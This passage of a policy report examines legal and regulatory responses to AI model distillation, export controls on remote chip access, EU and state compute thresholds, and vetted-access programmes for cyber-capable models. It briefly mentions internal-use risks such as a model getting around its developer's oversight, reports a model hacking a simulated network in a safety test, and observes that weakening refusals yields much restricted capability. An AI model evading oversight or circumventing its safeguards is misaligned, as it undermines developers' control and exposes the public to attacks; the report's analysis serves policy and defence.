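A 2020 decision by a federal appeals court in Atlanta gives developers some legal support against distillation. Compulife had a secret database of life-insurance prices, which people could look up one quote at a time on a public website. A competitor used a program to collect millions of quotes. The court held that taking enough quotes could amount to misappropriating the database, even though each quote was public. A developer could make the same argument about millions of answers from its model. The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's quotes came straight from its database, whereas an answer from Claude doesn't contain any of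 Claude's weights.

Federal trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get information. A distiller with a genuine account therefore has a good defence, though breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering might weaken it. A laboratory that used thousands of false accounts has a much weaker defence. The developer would have its strongest case if the distiller had used deceptive prompts to extract reasoning traces that the developer had encrypted.

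The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that favours stronger action against distillation. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) proposes that Congress pass a law treating foreign companies identified as distillers as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. This would help the government use a 2022 law that authorises sanctions for such theft. The government would also not have to show that the model's answers were secret.

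### Computer-fraud claims after a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover misuse of a genuine account, but it can apply once the developer has withdrawn permission. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that Power Ventures, which gathered its users' social-media accounts in one place, broke the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Facebook had also tried to block it.

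A developer that identifies a company distilling its model should therefore close that company's accounts and tell it in writing that it may not return. If the company comes back under false names, the developer has a much better claim. This kind of lawsuit requires at least $5,000 of losses in a year, and the cost of investigating a large campaign should easily exceed that.

Winning a lawsuit over distillation may not achieve much, because the defendant could be a Chinese company with few American assets, and a court can't remove a capability from published weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

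### The White House memorandum

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent memorandum NSTM-4 to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the government's four commitments: sharing information about distillers with AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

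The memorandum took effect immediately but created no offence or penalty, and Defense One (2026) reported that it named no companies. It made more cautious claims about distillation's effects than the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. Asia Times quotes the memorandum's statement that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a much lower cost.

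IAPS credits the memorandum with recognising that some distillation is legitimate, including in open-weight models and in services that companies offer their customers. It criticises the White House for not saying which legal powers it would use against offenders, and for ignoring the role of chips. A laboratory needs computing power to train a student model, so IAPS wants export officials to consider distillation when they decide who may buy or rent advanced processors.

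### What H.R. 8283 counts as an attack

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, eight days earlier. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

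- It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model.

A laboratory that uses thousands of false accounts meets the second condition and probably all three. A foreign start-up that opens one account in its own name, pays for its use and trains a rival model on the answers meets the third. This could include a start-up in London or Toronto because, although the bill is mainly about China and Russia, its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack.

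That definition excludes American companies, so xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, which Musk described in court, wouldn't put it on the government's list. Distilling Kimi K2.5 isn't covered either, even if Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, because the model is neither American nor closed. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports the bill, concedes that rules aimed at particular companies can't easily reach capabilities that spread through published weights.

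The bill lets officials infer a customer's purpose from the pattern of requests. They may consider the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, whether the requests focus on particular skills, and whether their timing matches the development of another model. Legitimate automated tests can produce some of these patterns, as suggested by the anonymous customer who complained about Anthropic's accusation.

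### Penalties in the House and Senate bills

A bipartisan group of four U.S. senators led by Bill Hagerty introduced S. 5252, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), on 5 August. Its definition is almost identical to the House bill's, but it refers to "extraction" instead of "querying". This wording may be better suited to the case of a laboratory that buys somebody else's logs, because that laboratory never queries the American model.

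Both bills would give the government 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the networks that supply them with false accounts. The government would also publish a list of the attackers. The bills differ more on what happens after that.

| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms count | The model owner's or an authorised provider's | The model owner's |
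| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add a company | Officials must add it |
| Assets within American control | The President may freeze them | The President must freeze them, unless a waiver applies |
| Status | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April; Congress hadn't passed it by mid-November | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |

The Entity List is a Commerce Department register of foreign companies that generally can't receive controlled American technology without a licence. The House bill seems to require a vote only on companies that carry out attacks after the government finishes its first assessment. If officials took all 180 days to finish it, that would leave a 30-day window before the vote was due. The BLADE Act also covers attacks identified in the first assessment.

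Under both bills, distillation can lead to sanctions, but fines and prison apply only to people who violate those sanctions, for example by making a forbidden payment to a listed company. A wilful violation of the underlying sanctions law can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

Sanctions on Chinese laboratories would also burden American companies. Just Security warns that freezing a laboratory's assets would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, companies with arrangements like the one behind Composer 2 might have to end them. The article recommends transition periods and exemptions to limit the disruption.

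It also argues that the President gets more leverage from optional sanctions, because the government can offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling. This counts against the BLADE Act's mandatory penalties, although the President could waive them by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The advantage of a mandatory rule is that a laboratory can't assume Washington will ignore the rule in exchange for something else in a trade negotiation.

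In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government on 15 November to pass the House bill. Two House members had introduced a milder bill in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the milder bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks, which means the institute would first have to define such an attack.

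### Threatened sanctions

The threats became more specific in July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. CTech quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and that sanctions and Entity List designations would be considered. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the government hadn't carried out the threat by mid-October. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for government action.

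CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that officials added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but made no additions between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. The reasons for the pause may have nothing to do with AI, but it makes a threat to use the list less frightening.

Listing a company doesn't necessarily stop it from distilling, either. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, on the list in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it had nevertheless distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. This isn't a fair test of the bills, because Z.AI had no reason to expect that it would be taken off the list if it stopped distilling, but a company already on the list does have less to lose by distilling.

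IAPS argues that laboratories distil because they expect to lose very little compared with what they gain, and that only government penalties can change this. China would probably respond to such penalties. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

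Congress is also considering restrictions on what the government buys. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Department of Defense to ban the use of models from companies including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Zhou explains that the ban would also cover models "substantially derived" from theirs through fine-tuning or distillation. Composer 2 would almost certainly count, because Cursor started from Moonshot's weights. It is less clear whether Thinking Machines' Inkling would, because only part of its training text came from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The provision was still a proposal in October.

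### Private terms as public law

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but objects to letting private terms of service determine who faces sanctions. Maldonado points out that these terms vary between providers, change often and can prohibit conduct that threatens nobody's security.

OpenAI makes an exception for training inside its own fine-tuning service, so a foreign customer who distils a model there has permission and isn't an attacker under the bill. If OpenAI removed the exception, the same training could become a model extraction attack without any action by Congress. OpenAI could also forgive one customer and report another for the same conduct.

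Maldonado would instead define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants explicit protection for academic research and security testing, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The public summary seems especially reasonable after the three agencies' advisory, which accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, including some that did not exist at the time of the alleged distillation.

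The narrower definition would miss some conduct that developers complain about. Alibaba's Singapore affiliates were known customers of OpenAI, so if they distilled its models from accounts in their own names, they committed no account fraud. A laboratory that buys logs may not have opened any accounts. Congress could separately cover knowing purchases from fraudulent networks, but a company that distils openly would face only a contract claim. That may be acceptable, since the developer knows who the customer is and can cut it off.

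### The competition objection

Clauses against building competing models also protect companies that are already ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that can write, program and answer questions about almost anything, so nearly every new language model competes with theirs. A small developer needs a rival's permission before it can use the best available tools to improve its own product.

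Henderson and Lemley argue that there are good reasons not to enforce many of these terms, because the terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and give developers something like a copyright where none should exist. They accept that without enforcement, developers would have fewer ways to prevent harmful uses, and they would prefer legislation that separates good uses from bad ones. However, the third condition in H.R. 8283 leaves developers much of the decision about which uses are good or bad.

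Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, see limited potential in improving how customers consent to such terms. They consider voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Even with voiding, a cautious customer may obey a clause that no court would uphold, and a penalty would address that problem.

The companies could also use cooperation against distillers to exclude a competitor. Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what the companies share, and calls for official guidance that would permit narrow exchanges of security information. Sharing the technical signs of a false-account network seems easy to defend, but an agreement among the three leading developers on which companies may buy their models would be much harder to justify.

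Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes the two professors as seeing a "certain hypocrisy" in defending training on the public's data as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same. Media organisations and artists are suing several American developers, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

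The developers can reply that their customers promised not to train competing models, whereas most people who put text on the public web never made their readers promise anything. That distinction helps the developers against an account holder, but not against somebody who found the model's answers on a public website. Any developer that trained on pirated books also disregarded other people's rights.

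A stronger reply is that leading models are expensive to develop, and fewer companies will pay for one if competitors can copy the results cheaply. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-sponsored the October bill, told Johnson that China could stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending. Harrigan didn't say where that figure came from. It implies at least a tenfold saving, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation cuts a developer's computing needs by that much. Sokhansanj wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. If the savings are modest, a ban on false accounts may be enough to protect investment in new models, and the case for banning open, paid distillation becomes much weaker.

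## Public rules triggered by export, release or training compute

Most government AI rules apply when someone exports an item, releases a model or trains one with more than a set amount of compute. Companies can easily avoid each of these triggers, and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have tried different ways to fix this.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On the usual reading of the rules, a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet.

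This gap predates the chip restrictions. In 2008 a company asked whether export rules applied to cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, replied that they did not (BIS, 2009). A company that supplies computing capacity isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so it doesn't have to ask about the customer's nationality. It also isn't the exporter of the results if a customer abroad takes them out of the country.

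BIS made some exceptions. Sending the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would be an export. A provider would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such help is highly probable, but the company that wrote to BIS had said it couldn't see what its customers were running.

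One existing rule did restrict remote use. A licence exception for exporting computers from the United States barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this ban did not apply to a cloud service if customers' work moved among many machines and nobody could tell which ones a customer was using. Its reason was that nobody could detect a breach under those conditions.

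The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign customer who uses a program on an American server sends data in and gets processed data back but never receives the program, so no software is exported. The opinion concerned encryption software that needed a licence for export to some foreign governments. Those governments could use it on an American server without a licence. GPLv2 had made the same distinction between giving someone a program and running it for them.

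### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to address remote access through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and it added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

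The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would add "remote access" to the acts that the Commerce Department can regulate under the main export-control law, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

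Representative Bill Huizenga explained the bill's aim during the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026): "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text is broader, covering any foreign person if the Secretary finds a serious enough risk.

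The bill gives Commerce a power but bans nothing until Commerce writes rules. Because the power covers any controlled item, not only chips, Commerce might also be able to use it for hosted models if it first put their weights or software under export control.

The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August.

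### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on remote access without the Remote Access Security Act. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Existing law gave BIS power over exports but did not explicitly mention remote access, as the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) pointed out. BIS therefore attached the new duty to the shipment of the chips. The AGPL similarly attaches a duty about hosting to the modification of a program, an act that copyright already covered.

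Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect supply, so adding a reseller shouldn't help.

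Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one data centre.

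The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre begins supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case.

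A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence for ordinary shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule considerably narrows but doesn't overturn the position BIS took in 2009 and 2014, that renting out computing isn't an export. But a data centre can lose its supply of chips if it rents too many of them to the wrong customers.

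### What the chip rule still misses

The limits of the rule leave several gaps.

The first is size. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s in each of two unconnected data centres stays below the threshold in both. Training one large model across separate sites is difficult, but a company can easily divide work such as answering users' questions or generating training data. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese customers. Separating it would be a lawful response to the rule.

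The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover chips that stay in American data centres, whoever rents them.

The rule exempts some uses, including commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running. Cloud providers told BIS in 2008 that they couldn't see this. They may be able to see more today, but the check would still depend heavily on the customer describing its use honestly.

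A company that uses a hosted model through an API pays for tokens rather than time on a chip. BIS might argue that this is indirect access to computing, but the rule is aimed at companies that want to train and run their own models. If the rule doesn't cover API customers, a Chinese developer can still use an American model running on American chips to generate training data.

When BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it deleted the export classification for model weights. BIS now restricts renting chips to Chinese companies but no longer has a specific control on sending them the finished model.

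### First reported effects

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published a week after the rule took effect, carries the Reuters report on Z.AI's delayed model GLM-5.5. One of its unnamed sources said the rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

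Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast, and BIS may grant some licences. Both companies also have an interest in how investors and the Chinese government see their difficulties. But if the forecast is even roughly right, chips rented abroad matter a great deal to Moonshot, and the old gap was large.

The chip rental market offers weak supporting evidence. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though rental prices fall for many reasons.

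### "Placing on the market" in the European Union

Unlike GPLv2, the European Union's AI Act can impose duties on a provider even if users never receive a copy of the software. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. A provider does this by making the model available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act's explanatory introduction lists APIs, software libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways to do this. A developer that keeps its weights in California and sells access to users in Lyon has therefore placed the model on the EU market.

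The rules also cover wrapper products. If a developer builds its own model into its own chatbot, the model counts as placed on the market. If another company builds a product on the model through an API, that company has duties for its product. The developer keeps its duties for the model and must give the company the technical information it needs.

### Models that a developer uses only internally

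A model can have large effects without reaching a customer, for example if its developer uses it to write software, run experiments or train other models. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A recital to the Act says that the duties should also not apply to a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights.

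The word "essential" is likely to cause arguments. Suppose a developer trains a very large model, keeps it private, and uses its answers to train a smaller one, which it sells. The smaller model couldn't exist without the large one, which is a good reason to treat the large one as covered. The developer could reply that the large model was only a research tool, and that it had stopped using the model before the product went on sale.

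California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly addresses internal use. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the report. But developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, such as a model getting around the developer's oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments of these internal-use risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

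SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models more clearly than the AI Act does. But it mostly requires developers to assess and report, and the public doesn't see the summaries.

### The one-third test for modified models

Under the AI Act, a company that changes another company's general-purpose model can take on a provider's responsibilities. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said this happens if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

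If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with a third of a legal threshold. For the largest models, this threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model is generally responsible only for the modification.

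The Commission's threshold of one-third of the original training compute spares thousands of small businesses from writing documentation for models they have barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Removing a model's safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and distillation also makes large changes with very little. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still decide that a modification below it was significant.

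### A distilled student below the threshold

The 10²⁵ threshold counts all the computing used to improve a model before deployment. The Act's recitals specifically include the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that another model writes. A developer must therefore count the computing its teacher model used to produce answers. On a natural reading, though, the count doesn't include the far larger amount used to train the teacher, because that computing was used to improve a different model.

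Suppose a developer trained a teacher model with 500 billion active weights on 40 trillion tokens. Another company downloads a base model with 32 billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens, and distils the teacher into it using five billion tokens of the teacher's answers. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per weight per token and generating text takes two.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
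|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 2 × 500 billion × 5 billion | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × 32 billion × 5 billion | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Student's total, without the teacher's training | Sum of the last three steps | 3.46 × 10²⁴ |

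The teacher is 12 times over the European threshold, and the student is at about 35% of it. Counting the synthetic data makes almost no difference, because the distillation adds less than 0.2% to the base model's total. To reach the 10²⁵ threshold, the company would need about 5.5 trillion tokens of answers, which would cost about $137 million at $25 per million tokens. If the count included the teacher's training, the student would be far over the threshold.

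The company's distillation also falls well below the one-third threshold. A third of the base model's training compute is about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations, and the distillation used roughly 1/190 of that. The training step alone would take about an hour on a rented cluster just below the limit in the American chip rule, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

DeepSeek's student of the same size kept 91% of R1's score on competition mathematics and 87% on graduate-level science questions. A student of a much larger teacher would probably keep less of its teacher's capability. By the same arithmetic, R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it was also below the threshold, and its student started from a base model that had used about as much computing.

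Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of performance several-fold. If the saving is threefold, the student performs like an ordinary model trained with 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act would presume that the ordinary model poses a systemic risk, but not the student.

The Commission can correct this by designating a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, after considering, among other things, its benchmark results, its size and how many people and businesses use it. This allows the Commission to act on what the model can do, but somebody has to notice and test the model first. SB 53 has no equivalent for the student model. Its compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't mention the compute another model uses to write the training data.

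### The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models explicitly. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the distilled model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

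This clause classified a student model by its teacher rather than by the student's own operation count. The student in the example might still have fallen outside it, since its maker downloaded the base model for free and would have spent far less than $5 million on the rest. The bill's duties also applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled a rival's model wouldn't qualify. The clause would mainly have covered the small, cheap versions that leading developers make of their own models.

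Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. California's definition of a frontier model has no distillation clause, which suggests that New York dropped its own. Confirming this would require checking the final amendments, because New York could have kept its clause while adopting the rest of California's definition.

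### How the repairs differ

Some of these repairs add a new deployment form to the list of acts a rule covers. Others base the rule on what a model can do, or restrict something that developers need and can't easily replace.

| Repair | Approach | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act, as the House passed it | Names a form: use over a network | Anything Commerce doesn't write a rule for |
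| November 2026 chip rule | Controls a scarce input: large clusters of advanced chips | Smaller or unconnected clusters, chips in the United States and probably API access |
| AI Act's "placing on the market" | Names several forms, including APIs | Purely internal use |
| SB 53's duties on internal use | Names a form: use by the developer itself | Models below 10²⁶ operations |
| One-third test | Aims to follow capability, but measures computing | Cheap changes with large effects |
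| Counting synthetic data | Names a form: training on another model's output | The computing that trained the teacher |
| Commission's power to designate models | Follows capability | Models nobody has tested |
| RAISE Act's distillation clause, as passed | Names a form, with a test of similar capability | Cheap students and small developers |

Rules that name the deployment forms they cover are the clearest for companies, because a developer can easily tell whether it offers an API. The AI Act's list is broad enough that a developer can't avoid it by hosting a model. But legislators have to know about a form before they can name it, and their definition may still miss the people who use that form most, as New York's did.

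A capability test could cover a distilled model however its developer trained it. But it is slower and less predictable than a compute threshold, because a company may not know whether its model qualifies until regulators have evaluated it. The AI Act therefore uses training compute as a first filter and lets the Commission designate exceptional models that fall below the threshold. This is a reasonable compromise while few developers can build powerful models below the threshold, but if distillation made such models common, the Commission would have many more to assess.

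Regulators can apply the chip rule without identifying a model. A laboratory needs thousands of advanced chips to train a large model, whatever it later does with the result, and only a few companies make them. That gives BIS more power over a data centre in Johor than a licence or contract would give a model developer. But the rule restrains distillation much less than it restrains ordinary training, because the distillation step needs so few chips. It affects distillers mainly by limiting the chips available to train the large base model they start from and to do reinforcement learning afterwards, and a company can download the base model for free.

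## Designing access controls that survive a change of form

A company that distils a strong model into a free, downloaded one needs few chips and stays under the compute thresholds, so the main public rules miss it. Whoever drafts an access control can look for gaps like this beforehand by asking six questions:

1. Which act triggers the control?
2. Can people get the same capability without that act?
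3. Who can see a breach?
4. Whom can the enforcer penalise?
5. What could people use instead?
6. How long must the control last?

API-only access, for example, depends on keeping the weights private, but a stranger can use the model through a transfer station without obtaining the weights. Even a control without that flaw may achieve little if a similar model is sold without checks on buyers, or if the control lasts three months and the people it protects need six months of protection.

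Hacking is a good subject for these questions, because two developers already reserve some of their models' abilities for vetted customers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in all 12 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. The median run cost $168, so a criminal with the same tool would need very little money.

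### Triggers written by function

An access rule can be based on what people can do with a model instead of how they get it. For example, the rule "nobody may give an unvetted person a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided" covers hosting, resale, fine-tuning and distillation without listing them.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls for controls that stop users from "building their own version" of a system to escape its restrictions. Under that wording, training a student model in order to avoid a developer's safeguards breaches structured access, although a narrower reading of the idea would not cover it.

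The drawback of a rule that names an ability is that somebody has to test which models have it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI used it. A regulator that wrote that test into law would already need a harder one to tell the strongest models apart.

A wrapper product can still get around a functional rule. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) notes that well-designed software and more computing power per task can draw stronger abilities out of an existing model. A model might therefore lack the abilities the rule covers when tested alone, but have them inside someone else's product, which the regulator never tested.

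### Duties that pass down the chain

A drafter can also require each company that passes on a capability to impose the same rule on the next. Ordinary contracts do this poorly because the developer often has no agreement with the final user. Anthropic shortens the chain in its *Cyber Verification Program*, under which security professionals get fewer refusals from Claude, by asking whether a firm's customers can direct the model.

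By default, an approved firm may use the programme only on its own systems. With separate approval, it may run a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and customers receive only finished work that staff have reviewed. It may also apply to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

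OpenAI's standard terms for its own programme, Daybreak, also limit approved companies to internal work. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike could build the models into security products and services. OpenAI then relies on those companies to know their customers.

One drawback of these duties is that an ordinary coding assistant can't qualify at Anthropic, because it lets people write prompts. The duties also don't cover everything a customer can do with finished work, such as using working attack code included in a firm's report. Duties on derived models are weaker still, because someone who holds the weights can ignore those duties, and the developer may never find out.

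### Verified identity across intermediaries

A cloud company usually knows more about its Claude customers than Anthropic does. Anthropic's programme addresses this by linking accounts. For example, a security firm that buys Claude through Google's cloud must open a free Anthropic account, verify its business there, run a command that proves it controls its Google project, and allow Google to share data with Anthropic. Google still bills the firm, but Anthropic knows who the customer is and can withdraw the extra access.

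An individual applicant needs a physical passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The method also depends on what the intermediary can support. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Bedrock doesn't yet allow.

Checking a person's identity establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a finding by the security company Bitsight that a hacking tool on sale in criminal forums runs on stolen API keys. Anthropic therefore makes programme members replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for its entry tier and require phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security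 keys since September.

Such measures shorten the time a stolen key works, but they do much less to stop an approved employee from running requests for an outsider, as a transfer station does on a larger scale.

### Tiered access for vetted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both grant more access when they do more checking. The table combines Anthropic's tiers with those in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

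| Tier | Who can apply | Main use | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 users; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |
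| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive security work | Identity or business verification |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Vulnerability research, testing exploits | Separate approval, and another for GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how vetted access changes the share of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together, that its models complete. The public model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around the model, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserved for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

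The difference in skill was much smaller. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests but lost on others, including the standard version of a difficult exploit-writing benchmark. So the public model already had much of the ability, and the vetted tier mostly removed its refusals. Anyone who found another way to weaken those refusals could get much of what Daybreak Red offers without applying.

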